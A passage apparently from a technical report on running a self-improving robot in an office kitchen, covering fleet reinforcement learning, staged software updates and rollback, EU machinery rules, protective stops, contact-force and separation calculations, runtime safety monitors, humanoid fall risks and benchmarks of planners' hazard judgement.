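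4. The software uses these estimates to label each movement positive or negative.
5. The policy trains on all the recordings, good and bad, with the labels as an extra input. At work it always receives the "positive" label, so it favours the kind of movement that made progress.

The score behind the label is called the advantage. Leaving out some scaling, the advantage of a movement that takes N steps is

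A = (steps remaining before) − (steps remaining after) − N

Suppose the robot is loading a plate and the value function estimates that 600 steps remain. If the estimate is 520 after 50 steps, it has dropped by 80, which is 30 more than the steps taken, so the advantage A is +30. If the plate slips and the estimate is 700 after those 50 steps, A is −150. A movement gets a positive label if its advantage is above a threshold set for that task.

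This training more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on making espresso and folding varied laundry, compared with a model trained only on demonstrations of the task. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight. Physical Intelligence gives a longer span in its announcement, from 5:30 am to 11:30 pm, perhaps because it includes breaks.

A 13-hour run can still include mistakes. In the formal tests, the robot had 200 seconds to make a double espresso. At that pace, it could attempt 234 in 13 hours, and a 5 percent failure rate would spoil about 12 of them.

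The method can also remove a specific bad habit. The robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down, but after two rounds of 600 attempts each, it folded the shirt correctly 97 percent of the time. At twenty tasks a day, the kitchen robot would need two months to collect 1,200 attempts, even if it did only the task being corrected.

A fleet collects experience faster than a single robot. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on eight tasks with 16 two-armed robots. The policy reached an average success rate of 95 percent, typically after a few hours of practice.

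*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a system that used up to 96 robots. It started with a policy that people had already trained with demonstrations and corrections, then improved it without people taking over the robots again. After a failure, the software takes up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end and searches the successful attempts for similar moments. The policy then trains more often on what the robots did in those moments, and it never copies the failed movements.

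The success rate on a phone-packaging task rose from 79.2 percent before the training to 98.3 percent afterwards, or from 25 failures in 120 trials to 2. The trials used two robots that had contributed no training data, so the improvement carried over to other machines of the same type.

In both the 96-robot project and Physical Intelligence's, people still judged the outcome of each attempt and reset the scene afterward. An office kitchen has nobody to do either. If the robot judges its own work with the imperfect check described earlier, about six failures a month will enter the training data as successes. Six in more than 500 is a small share, but they will probably all be the same mistake, and the policy will learn to repeat it.

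### Contradictory labels in Astribot's data

Astribot, the maker of PHILIA, uses a similar method and had a problem with the labels. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* reports that the company's software first scored each camera frame separately, while the policy learns movements in sequences of 32 steps. The sequences for two neighbouring frames share 31 of those steps. If the threshold is 0.50 and one frame scores 0.51 and the next 0.49, the policy learns that one movement is good and an almost identical one is bad.

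Astribot now combines the scores across each batch before applying the threshold. If the labels still flip back and forth, it smooths them over time. This should reduce the flipping, because neighbouring batches have nearly the same average, but Astribot's experiments do not measure the effect.

The two companies also disagree about takeovers. Amin and colleagues label every human correction as positive because they assume experts correct well. Astribot doesn't assume this and checks sample recordings before training on them. Its approach looks safer for an office, where the helper may be a coworker who has never steered a robot arm. Even Amin and colleagues concede that expert operators can't guarantee corrections of consistent quality.

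### When an update makes the robot worse

A policy uses the same network weights for many jobs, so training it to load the dishwasher also changes the weights it uses to open the fridge. Researchers call the loss of old skills that results catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is to keep old recordings in the training data, as Wang and colleagues do. Amin and colleagues instead start each round of training from the original pretrained model rather than the latest version, which they found helped avoid drift.

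Researchers still know little about how much a policy forgets over months of such updates. Amin and colleagues train a separate specialist for each task and test it only on that task, so their results don't show which other tasks it can no longer do.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later general model roughly matched the specialists on espresso, laundry and box tasks, which removes the need for a separate model for each. The general model did worse on all of these tasks when it was trained without recordings of earlier policies' test runs. A single model is easier for a site to manage, but every update to it affects every job.

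There are measured cases of updates that made something worse:

- **Speed.** When Amin and colleagues trained a robot to assemble boxes, its success rate rose after the first round but its output per hour fell. Output doubled only after the second round. A factory that installed the first version would have had a more reliable but slower robot.
- **Choice of ability.** In Astribot's test of request sorting, Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right ability for 91.9 percent of robot requests and the newer Opus 4.8 for 90.4 percent. That is a difference of three requests out of 198 and could easily be chance, but the upgrade clearly brought no large gain.
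- **Supervision.** As Berman and colleagues found, the newer Mythos Preview supervised a robot arm less well on familiar tasks than two older Claude models.

A policy that learns at a single site may also stop following instructions. Ai and colleagues explain that if a robot always does the same thing in a given scene, the trained model will often ignore the instruction and repeat the usual action. They tested this by asking a robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when all the training data showed the reverse. Their new model did much better than earlier ones, but on this task it needed a generated picture of the goal as well as the verbal instruction. After putting 500 mugs in the left-hand cupboard, the kitchen robot might well keep using it when people ask for the right-hand one.

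Average scores can hide all of this. An average of 95 percent across eight tasks could mean 99 percent on seven of them and 67 percent on the eighth. The kind of failure can also change while the number of failures stays the same. If the old policy left 30 mugs a month on the counter, and the new one leaves 27 and drops three on the floor, the success rate is the same but the kitchen is more dangerous.

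Rare failures are hard to find in a short test. If the new policy drops a glass once in 200 tasks, it has a 55 percent chance of dropping none in 120 trials. At 600 tasks a month, it would drop about three glasses a month. The site would need about 600 trials without a drop to be 95 percent confident that the drop rate is below one in 200.

### Releasing an update in stages

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of how to justify trust in robots, argues that a better average score is not enough to justify releasing an update. It proposes that the people responsible first work out what a change could affect. Changes include a new gripper or a recalibrated camera as well as new software. A small change may need only a few targeted tests, while a change to the robot's body or core behaviour may require a new evaluation of the whole system. The survey does not test these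 proposals, but they fit the failures described above.

A site can borrow the stages from ordinary software practice and adapt them to a machine that moves.

| Stage | What happens | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The new policy receives recorded images from past jobs, including every known failure, and engineers compare its proposed movements with what worked | Anything after its first different movement, because a recording can't react |
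| Shadow running | The new policy computes movements during real work while the old one still controls the arm | Whether its own grasps would hold |
| One robot first | One robot uses the new policy under supervision, starting with plastic cups | Rare failures, and trouble on robots with different wear |
| Wider release | The remaining robots get the update a few at a time | Faults that take weeks to develop |

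Replay takes few resources and catches old mistakes that have come back. Shadow running tests the new policy under current conditions, such as today's lighting and mugs bought last week. Neither shows whether the robot's hand will drop a glass, so the supervised stage matters most. An office with only one robot can't compare the old and new policies on separate robots, but it can limit the new policy to one job and keep the old policy for the rest.

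The supervised stage also takes the longest. At twenty tasks a day, 600 trials take a month, so if a new model arrives every month, the site will never finish testing one before the next is due. It could skip some updates or share test results with other sites that run the same version on the same type of robot. Otherwise it has to accept a higher risk of rare failures and keep the robot away from glass.

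Limiting what an update can change makes it easier to test. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes a method that leaves the large model unchanged while the robot practises. A small added network learns to adjust the movements the large model proposes, and the training penalises large adjustments. After training on 15 minutes of robot data, collected over two hours, the robot inserted a network cable much faster than before, and half of its attempts were faster than any of the human demonstrations.

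If the site switches on the small network only while the robot plugs in cables, the robot's other skills stay the same. But people nearby will notice if the robot moves faster, and an arm that moves twice as fast has four times the energy in a collision. The protective stops and the limits on speed and force should therefore be outside any part of the system that learns.

*Physical AI* distinguishes between releasing new weights and activating them on a robot. A robot can download an update at any time once it has confirmed who sent it, but it should activate the update only at its dock with empty hands. Before activation, the site's operators should write down which results will make them return to the previous version, such as one broken glass or twice the usual number of interventions in a day. Otherwise, people who have waited months for a new skill may find reasons to keep the update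 despite bad results.

### What a rollback leaves behind

Rolling back to the old policy takes a few minutes if the site has kept the old weights and the settings and calibration that go with them. With a cloud model, rolling back may be impossible because the provider may have withdrawn the old version. A site that depends on a cloud planner should ask for a guaranteed period of overlap between the old and new versions.

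Even a perfect rollback restores only the software. Suppose the robot spent a week under the new policy stacking mugs three high in a different cupboard. After the rollback, it may pull a stack over because such stacks are new to the old policy. The rollback also can't repair a broken glass, and colleagues who have got used to the new cupboard will keep putting mugs there.

The robot's records need checking too. During that week, the memory system may have stored a lesson that mugs belong in stacks, and the training data will contain about a hundred attempts by a faulty policy. If every record lists the software version that produced it, a technician can find these entries and remove or correct them. Without version numbers, the next round of training may bring the fault back. After a rollback, the robot should also inspect the kitchen before it resumes work, as it would after a person had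 taken over.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, an office in the European Union will also have to consider Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery. As adopted in 2023, the regulation requires an independent body to assess systems that use machine learning to ensure a safety function and whose behaviour evolves fully or partly by itself. A learned person detector that stops the arm could fall under this rule, but a policy that only decides how to grasp a mug generally would not, even if it were retrained every week.

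The regulation also defines a "substantial modification", a physical or digital change to a machine already on the market or in service that meets three conditions. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes further protection necessary. That protection must be either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. A business that makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the whole machine. If the machine is part of an assembly and the change affects only that machine's safety, the duties don't extend to the other machines.

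A monthly update that the manufacturer planned for and included in its risk assessment would therefore normally not count. But an office that fine-tunes its own robot to carry pans of boiling water could legally become the manufacturer if the job requires new protective sensors wired into the robot's safety controls. Lawmakers can still amend the duties or the date, so the office should check the current consolidated text before it starts training.

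## Preventing injury and stopping safely

Even with good software, the kitchen robot is a heavy, powered machine in a room that people use. Kevin Reese, a safety engineer at Digit's maker, Agility Robotics, leads the international project to write a safety standard for balancing robots. According to ZDNet Korea, he named falls, collisions, trapping, crushing and dropped loads among the hazards to manage.

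| Hazard | How it could happen in the kitchen |
|---|---|
| Impact | The arm swings round with a plate and hits someone reaching for the kettle |
| Crushing | The gripper closes on a finger, or a wheel rolls over a foot |
| Trapping | The base pins someone against the counter, so they can't back away |
| Dropped load | A pan slips from the gripper and hot water splashes the nearest person |
| Fall | A humanoid loses its balance and lands on someone |

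Even a small risk of collision adds up over a long stay. If people come within reach of the robot 50 times a day, that makes 12,500 encounters in a year of 250 working days. If each encounter had a one in 10,000 chance of a collision, there would be about one collision a year.

### Protective stops and functional safety

A protective stop automatically halts the robot when it crosses a safety limit, such as a minimum distance from a person. It has to work even when the policy is wrong, the planner is slow and nobody is near the emergency button.

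Functional safety is engineering that gives a protective function a known and very low probability of failing when needed. The standard ISO 13849-1 grades these functions from performance level a, the lowest, to level e. A level d function must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and a level e function less than one per ten million. One robot running continuously would take 114 years to reach a million hours, but 1,000 robots would reach that total in six weeks. A dangerous failure injures someone only if a person is in the way at the time.

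Engineers usually reach the higher levels with duplicate sensors, processors and switches that check one another and stop the machine if they disagree. They also keep the software simple enough for an assessor to examine. Nobody can examine the billions of weights in a large VLA in the same way, and testing is a poor substitute. To be 95 percent confident that a policy fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, a manufacturer would need to run it for about three million hours without a dangerous failure, and might have to start again after every update.

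The protective layer should therefore have its own sensors and processor and be able to stop the robot whatever the policy outputs.

Agility Robotics found that the location of this safety layer also matters. *Built for the Real World* recounts that by the third generation of Agility's Digit robot, the robot's only functional safety feature was a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but communication problems could make the robot fall. It later put a dedicated industrial computer on board, which can intervene if the main software has a bug or makes a bad decision.

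Completely separating the safety system from the task software causes unnecessary stops, because a simple safety controller can't distinguish a person from a trolley and has to stop for both. Amit Goel of Nvidia, which sells safety computers for robots, told Mint that the two systems need to exchange information often. The robot could then keep working when a nearby person is not in danger, but the exchange also makes the systems more dependent on each other. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that even duplicate parts may share software, calibration, communication links or a power supply, so a single fault could disable both.

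Some protective layers now also contain learned parts, such as the person detectors that may need independent assessment under the EU Machinery Regulation. A detector that missed one person in 100,000 would miss someone about every 100 days in a warehouse with 1,000 encounters a day. A laser scanner that stops the robot for any nearby object would detect many of the people it missed, but would also cause more unnecessary stops. Agility says developers should measure how often such detectors fail and keep checking them in service, because their performance can drift.

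### How far away the robot has to start stopping

Robot standards give a formula for the protective separation distance, S, the distance from a person at which the robot has to start reacting:

S = human speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot speed × reaction time + stopping distance + allowances

The first term is how far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops. The next two are how far the robot moves while it reacts and while it brakes. The allowances cover measurement errors and the person's arm reaching ahead of their body.

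Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, a common assumption in machine safety, towards a robot travelling at 1 metre per second. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.4 seconds, over a distance of 0.2 metres. With 0.2 metres of allowances:

S = 1.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.3 m

If a language model makes the decision to stop and takes 3 seconds, the result is very different:

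S = 1.6 × 3.4 + 1 × 3 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 8.8 m

Planners typically take seconds to decide, so they can't be relied on to stop the robot before it hits someone. With a delay that long, the robot would have to keep farther from people than most office kitchens allow, so it would have to stand still whenever anyone was in the room. A model that answered in 0.3 seconds would need only 1.8 metres of separation, but its developers would still have to show that it almost never fails to detect a person.

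In a narrow kitchen, even a distance of 1.3 metres might force the robot to stop each time someone wanted milk. If it slowed to 0.25 metres per second instead, with the same reaction time and braking force, the distance would fall to about 0.6 metres. The robot would get less done at lunchtime, but it wouldn't have to stop completely.

The distance the robot needs also changes as it ages. If worn brakes increase the stopping time from 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, the robot needs 1.7 metres. Software that still uses 1.3 metres will begin stopping the robot too late, and people may not notice until someone walks straight towards it. A technician should measure the stopping time regularly, with the heaviest load the robot carries.

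### Limits on contact

Some jobs, such as handing someone a mug, require the robot to come very close to people, so it has to limit the force of any contact. *From bits to atoms*, a survey of robot safety by Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), notes that the specification ISO/TS 15066 lists limits on force, pressure and energy for the human body. ISO has moved this material into part 2 of its industrial robot standard, ISO 10218.

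A rough calculation treats the body as a spring. The peak force in a collision is then

F = v × √(k × m)

where v is the speed of the collision and k is the stiffness of the body part. The effective mass, m, combines the moving masses of the robot and the person: 1/m = 1/m(robot) + 1/m(person).

Suppose the arm has a moving mass of 10 kg and the person's upper body has a mass of 40 kg, so their reduced mass, m, is 8 kg. If the chest has a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and the force limit for a brief blow is 280 newtons, the arm may move at up to 0.63 metres per second. If the arm is holding a 5 kg stack of plates, the maximum speed drops to 0.54 metres per second.

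Trapping a person is more dangerous than only hitting them, because they can't move away with the blow and the motors may keep pushing. Suppose the limit for a lasting squeeze is 140 newtons. If the person has their back against the counter, the empty arm can move at no more than 0.28 metres per second, and it must stop pushing once it touches them.

Limiting a robot's force does little to prevent injuries from some tools and loads. A knife can cut with very little force, and boiling water can scald someone the robot never touches. An arm that is safe when empty may therefore be dangerous when carrying a pan, so the site's operators have to assess each tool and load as well as the robot.

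### Monitors that override the policy

A protective stop interrupts the robot's work, so many designs also use a runtime monitor. This is a program that checks each movement the policy proposes and changes it if the robot is getting too close to a limit. One common method is a control barrier function. It uses a quantity h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit, and it requires that

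rate of change of h ≥ −a × h

where a is a positive constant. The closer the robot gets to the limit, the more slowly it may approach.

In the kitchen, h could be the robot's distance from a person minus 0.5 metres. If a is 1 per second, the robot may approach a person standing 2 metres away at up to 1.5 metres per second. At 1 metre, it may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second, and at 0.5 metres it may not come any closer. If the policy proposes 0.8 metres per second at 1 metre, the monitor reduces the speed to 0.5 metres per second.

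If h starts out positive and the condition always holds, mathematicians can prove that h never becomes negative. The proof is valid whatever the policy proposes, which is a great advantage with a learned policy that nobody fully understands. But it depends on several assumptions:

- The measured distance is correct and up to date.
- The monitor has an accurate model of how the robot moves.
- The motors and brakes can carry out the corrected command in time.
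- At least one permitted movement always exists.

The last assumption can easily fail. If someone 1 metre away walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the robot has to back away at 1.1 metres per second to meet the condition, which it can't do if there is a cupboard behind it.

The other assumptions may hold at first but fail months later. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists sensor drift, delayed information and weak braking among the faults that can make a planned action unsafe. A camera that has shifted in its mount can make a person seem farther away than they are, and the monitor will then let the robot move too fast.

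Feng and colleagues suggest measuring how often the robot satisfies its barrier conditions and how quickly its hardware safety switches respond. A site could track both and call a technician if either gets worse. The site still needs a separate protective stop in case this monitoring fails.

### Why cutting the power can be dangerous

Most machines become safer when they lose power. For example, a fixed arm or a wheeled robot with brakes stays where it is. But a dynamically stable robot, such as a humanoid, needs power to constantly correct its balance, and it falls without it. An emergency button that cuts the power could therefore make a humanoid fall on the person who pressed it.

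David Brandt points out in *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit* that a software error can have the same effect. He considers the fall of any such machine over 30 kg a physical hazard. Brandt is chief technology officer of Universal Robots, which makes robot arms and so has a commercial reason to emphasise the drawbacks of legs, but his argument is physically sound.

Agility's newest humanoid, Digit 5, weighs 129 kg and stands 1.81 metres tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, a fall releases about 1,100 joules. That is more than 500 times the energy of the empty arm in the contact example at its maximum speed, so limits on arm force don't protect people from a falling robot.

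A fall is also quick. If the robot tips over like a rigid pole from a lean of 5 degrees, it hits the floor after about 1.3 seconds, with its head moving at about 7 metres per second. Someone walking towards it would cover 2 metres in that time. To stay clear, they would have to be almost 4 metres away when the fall began, or notice it and stop.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that stopping at once can itself be dangerous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or in contact with something. So designers have to choose the least dangerous way to end each kind of action.

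### Alternatives to a sudden fall

Instead of losing power immediately, which engineers call a category 0 stop, a humanoid robot can crouch under control. In a category 1 stop, the machine comes to rest under control before losing power. Agility Robotics' Digit does this by keeping its motors powered until it can stop without falling (heise online, *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*). It also stops this way when it loses communication.

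Crouching takes time. If the robot needs 1.5 seconds to crouch and everything else in the first distance example stays the same, the separation distance grows from 1.3 to 3.1 metres. Crouching also requires working legs and power, so it won't help if the fault is in the main battery, unless the robot has a reserve. A crouched robot may block a walkway until it can stand up again.

If a knee joint stops responding on 4NE1, an 80 kg humanoid made by the German company Neura Robotics, the robot first tries to recover its balance. If that fails, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building, founder David Reger told Mint. This should keep most of its weight from landing on someone a metre or two away, but anyone right next to it could still get hurt, and whatever it is carrying will fall. Mint reports no test results for the design.

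A wheeled base avoids most of the risk of falling. Yuzhe Qin, co-founder of the robot maker Dexmate, says his company keeps the centre of mass low by putting the battery and electronics in the base. His claim to Mint that the robot "will not fall" is too strong for a permanent site, since even the small wheeled robot in Butter-Bench went over the edge of some stairs. Wheels also need smooth floors and ramps, and a wide base takes up room in a narrow aisle. But a wheeled robot with brakes can usually stop without toppling, which makes it the better choice for an office kitchen on one level.

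Keeping robots and people apart is the most reliable alternative and the most restrictive. Agility has so far kept every Digit at customer sites behind physical barriers when the robot could endanger workers. In Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), its chief business officer, Daniel Diez, gives the enclosure size as 10 by 20, presumably in feet. At that size, 150 robots would need about 2,800 square metres of enclosed floor. The barriers also rule out jobs in aisles where people work. An office could get some separation without adding barriers by locking the kitchen at night and leaving the heavy lifting until then.

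### Standards for robots that balance

The current standards leave a gap for humanoids in factories. According to ISO's *Robotics* (2025), ISO 10218-1 covers industrial robots and excludes service robots that the public can reach. The standard treats a robot as an incomplete machine, so whoever installs it has to assess the finished application. In its proposal for a new standard, ISO explains that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots.

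| Standard | What it covers | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and -2 | Industrial robots and their installation | Current editions date from 2025 |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Published |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots outside industry | First published in 2014; buyers should check for a newer edition |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in industrial workplaces | Committee draft; publication expected by mid-2028 |

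ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. According to ISO, the draft is under committee review and covers two-legged, four-legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade group, said the project won approval in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries. She called the target date of about May 2028 fast for a standard, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*.

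The new standard will cover humanoids only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it leaves out homes and probably also an office kitchen open to visitors. For those places, ISO points to ISO 13482. ISO plans to develop a separate second part with advice on fitting a balancing robot into a particular workplace.

Companies don't have to follow these standards unless a law or contract requires it, but Franklin expects customers and regulators to make them hard to avoid. Researchers have been slow to adopt them. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety, while fewer covered standards or cybersecurity.

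### Digit 5 and its certification

Agility announced Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 in a press release titled *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*. By cooperative safety, the company means that the robot can share a space with people at a safe distance without barriers.

Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that Digit 5 can move out of the way, stop or sit down when it detects someone. Lights and sounds warn people before it moves, and a separate safety controller triggers the protective responses if someone gets too close. The robot detects people with AI software running on an Nvidia computer, so these responses depend partly on a learned detector.

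Digit 5 has no reported safety certificate yet. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, described the Nvidia computer as part of a safety case the company is still building, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. techAU writes that Agility expects the robot to carry the CE mark, which it needs for sale in the European Union, but has yet to obtain certification. The first customers should get access in the first half of 2027.

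Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* reports that an earlier Digit robot passed an inspection at an online retailer's warehouse. The inspector was a nationally recognised testing laboratory, a private laboratory approved by the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA. The inspection covered an older robot working behind barriers at one site, so it doesn't show that Digit 5 can work safely without them.

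In *While others build prototypes, Digit is safely at work*, Agility says it built Digit "to comply with" several standards, including ISO 10218 and ISO 13849. This is the company's own claim, and certification would need an outside assessor. NVIDIA (2026) says its inspection laboratory, which works with Agility, helps companies prepare for third-party certification.

Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that SGS Fimko, a Finnish testing company, had certified its MR-1 robot arm to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1. The arm works near people without a fence, and all its safety features meet performance level d. A buyer of Digit 5 should ask for the same details: the exact model, the standard, the performance level and the name of the assessor. Until ISO 25785-1 is finished, though, no humanoid can be certified to a standard written for balancing robots.

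### The humanoid incidents of 2026

Several videos of humanoid robots striking people or moving out of control spread widely in 2026. Mint mentions two of the incidents, and Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* describes two from September, relying on Reuters reporting for one of them.

| Incident | Cause | Autonomy | Injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| A humanoid danced uncontrollably in a restaurant | Unknown | Unknown | No details |
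| A humanoid kicked a small child during a performance in China | Unknown | Unknown | No details |
| A humanoid kicked its developer during a demonstration in China | Unknown | Unknown; he was holding a remote control | None |
| A humanoid called Syoma made kicking movements at a customer who had pushed it in a shop in Saratov, Russia | Unknown | Unknown | No details |

Employees had to step in to stop the robot in the Saratov video. Adevărul points out that the robot's movements could have come from its programming, from sensors that responded to the push, or from a remote operator. The video doesn't show that the robot decided to attack, although viewers compared it to the *Terminator* films.

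The kick in the Chinese demonstration also knocked the remote control out of the developer's hand. If the remote was his only way to stop the robot, he could not have stopped it after the kick. A site should have a stop button outside the robot's reach, and the robot should stop safely on its own when it loses contact with the remote.

All four incidents happened at performances or in places open to customers, where people can get close to a robot without training. They show that some operators let the public within kicking distance of robots that nobody could stop in time, but they are too few and too poorly documented to show how often humanoids hurt people.

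Humanoid makers told Mint that they were unaware of anyone who had been seriously hurt or killed by one of the machines. This is limited evidence of safety, because the makers have an interest in the answer and may not hear about every accident. Their statement also leaves out minor injuries. Most humanoids have gone to laboratories, classrooms and shows, and many of those in real jobs work behind barriers, so they have probably spent few hours in total close to people. Tangermann notes that other types of warehouse robot have been involved in injuries and deaths.

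Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours at customer sites, according to Claims Journal. Even if nobody suffered a serious injury in that time, the true rate could be as high as one serious injury per 22,000 hours or so, at 95 percent confidence. For a robot that works 4,000 hours a year, that is about one every five and a half years. The 65,000 hours also came from earlier models working behind barriers, so they provide very little evidence about a humanoid that shares an aisle with people.

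## Unsafe requests, unnoticed hazards and tampering

The kitchen robot could poison someone while staying within every limit on speed and force. If it scrubbed the sink with bleach and then poured in an acidic descaler, the two would react and release chlorine gas. It could also leave the cooker on after removing the pan, or hand a small child a knife. Each movement would go as planned, so neither the protective stop nor the runtime monitor would trigger.

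Existing safety standards cover immediate harm on impact, and machinery standards also cover burns and electric shocks from the machine itself. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a robot safety laboratory called Convergent Robotics, slightly overstate the gap when they argue that existing standards cover only impact harm. But no standard for a robot arm can list which products under an office sink are dangerous to mix.

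Harmless requests can also lead to hazards. *OGAM* (2026) describes a test in which the policy OpenVLA received 87 generated instructions and completed none of the 24 that were feasible. In 43 episodes it instead carried out or visibly attempted a task from its training, and 13 episodes produced hazards that nobody had requested. When told to "put the rack in the stove", it turned the stove on and left it unattended. A success rate alone would count that episode the same as one in which the robot stood still.

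Planners make similar mistakes at a higher level. *VESTABENCH* (Sadhu, Chen and Pesaranghader, 2025) gave language models simulated chores with separate goals for success and safety. In one chore, the model succeeds if a slice of toast ends up on the plate, but the result is safe only if the toaster is off. On a set of 100 tasks, GPT-4.1-Mini had a success rate of 54 percent and a safety rate of 38 percent, even with a stronger model criticising its plans. The safety rate was 67 percent on simple tasks and 33 percent on complex ones. Without safety guidelines in the prompt, the overall safety rate dropped to 28 percent. Newer and larger models would probably do better.

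### A cloth on Monday and a heater on Tuesday

Some hazards build up from actions that are each safe on their own. For example, a robot hangs a damp cloth beside a switched-off heater one afternoon, and a colleague turns the heater on the next morning without noticing the cloth. Checking each action separately would miss the hazard.

Engineers can write the missing rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen over time:

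G ¬(heater_on ∧ cloth_near)

G means "at every moment", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and", so the rule is that the heater must never be on while cloth is near. A monitor records whether each of these two conditions is true and updates the record after every event.

| Event | Cloth near | Heater on | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot hangs up the cloth | True | False | Kept |
| The robot proposes to switch the heater on | True | True, if it went ahead | The monitor blocks the action |
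| A colleague switches the heater on | True | True | Broken |

The monitor can block the robot's actions but not the colleague's. Once the rule is broken, the robot can only remove the cloth or warn someone, and it may be in another room. The site would do better to forbid the robot to leave cloth near the heater at all. This stricter rule takes away a convenient place to dry cloths, but it covers only what the robot controls, so it doesn't depend on what anyone else does.

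Rules about finishing something are harder to enforce. "If you open the fridge, close it" becomes

G(fridge_open → F fridge_closed)

where F means "at some later moment". A short test has an end, so a monitor can refuse to let the planner declare the task finished while the fridge is open. At a permanent site, the planner may drop the task when something more urgent comes up. The rule then remains technically unbroken while the milk goes warm, because the robot could still close the fridge next week. Rules for a permanent site therefore need deadlines, such as two minutes for the fridge, and the monitor has to keep counting after the robot has moved on to another job.

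### The safety module from Brown University

Yang, Raman and colleagues, in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, built a module that applies such rules to a language model's plans:

1. A person writes each rule in English.
2. A language model translates it into temporal logic.
3. An expert checks the formula, which is easier than writing one from scratch.
4. The software combines the formulas into an automaton, a map of the permitted situations and the steps between them.
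5. Before each action, the monitor checks whether the next situation is on the map. If it isn't, the module blocks the action, explains which rule it would break and asks the planner for another.

The explanation matters because a planner that only learns "blocked" will probably propose much the same thing again.

Yang and colleagues tested the module on 20 simulated household tasks with up to five rules each. GPT-4 did the planning and the translation. With everyday rules about objects and rooms, the results were:

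| Version | Success rate | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 94% | 30% |
| Rules written in the prompt | 100% | 56% |
| Module, translations unchecked | 88% | 94% |
| Module, translations checked by an expert | 98% | 100% |

Unchecked translations made the robot less safe and less useful, since a wrong formula can forbid something harmless. In a simpler test with rules only about the order of rooms, the unchecked module completed 76 percent of tasks and the checked one completed 98 percent.

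The team then ran two tasks on a real Spot, a four-legged robot, with up to ten rules each. The module again had a safety rate of 100 percent. With the rules in the prompt instead, the rate was 75 percent for fewer than five rules and zero for more than five. GPT-4 is old, and current models could probably follow longer lists. Still, an office could easily collect fifty rules in a year, and the module checks every rule equally strictly, however long the list.

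In three further tests where the rules contradicted the task, the module stopped without breaking a rule, while the planners without it still tried to finish the task.

### The cloth the robot never saw

The 100 percent figure depends on Yang and colleagues' assumption that the software always has the correct value for every fact, an assumption that does not hold in a real kitchen. In simulation they read the values from the simulator, and on Spot they gave the planner access to the objects' states.

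If a colleague drops a cloth behind the heater, the robot's record still has "cloth near" as false. When someone asks the robot to turn the heater on, the monitor applies the rule correctly to the false record and approves. The proof guarantees safety only if the record matches the room. A rule in *VASO* (2026) has the same limit. It requires a ground robot to stop whenever "people_observed" is true, so a person the camera misses doesn't trigger it.

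Perception errors could matter more than errors of logic. Suppose the robot switches the heater on 100 times each winter, a cloth is nearby on 5 of those occasions, and the camera misses one cloth in ten. Even a monitor with perfect logic will then approve a fire hazard about once every two winters.

Giving each fact a third value, "unknown", would partly solve this. Every fact would start as unknown and become unknown again when the robot's memory of it was too old. The monitor would then block the heater until the robot had looked at the area within, say, the last minute. The robot would find a cloth in plain view that it hadn't checked for before, but not one behind the heater, so the heater still needs its own thermal cut-out.

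### Tests of physical common sense

No site can write a rule for every hazard, so the planner also needs general judgement. The best-known tests of this judgement are Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks, which began with *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). The paper also reports tests of written "constitutions", which are general rules in the spirit of Asimov's laws of robotics, and of software that amends these rules when they lead to bad answers.

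*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, whose scenarios are based on reports from American emergency departments, such as one about a three-year-old with a pill from a grandmother's pill case, and on the kinds of limits found in industrial robot standards.

Leading models did well as long as they only had to read. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the likeliest injury from four choices 92.3 percent of the time on average. Scores fell as the questions came closer to a robot's work:

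- **Actions.** The best score was 74 percent for judging whether a proposed action would raise, lower or remove the risk.
- **Video.** Accuracy at recognising risks was 27 points lower than with text for Opus 4.1 and 40 points lower for GPT-5.
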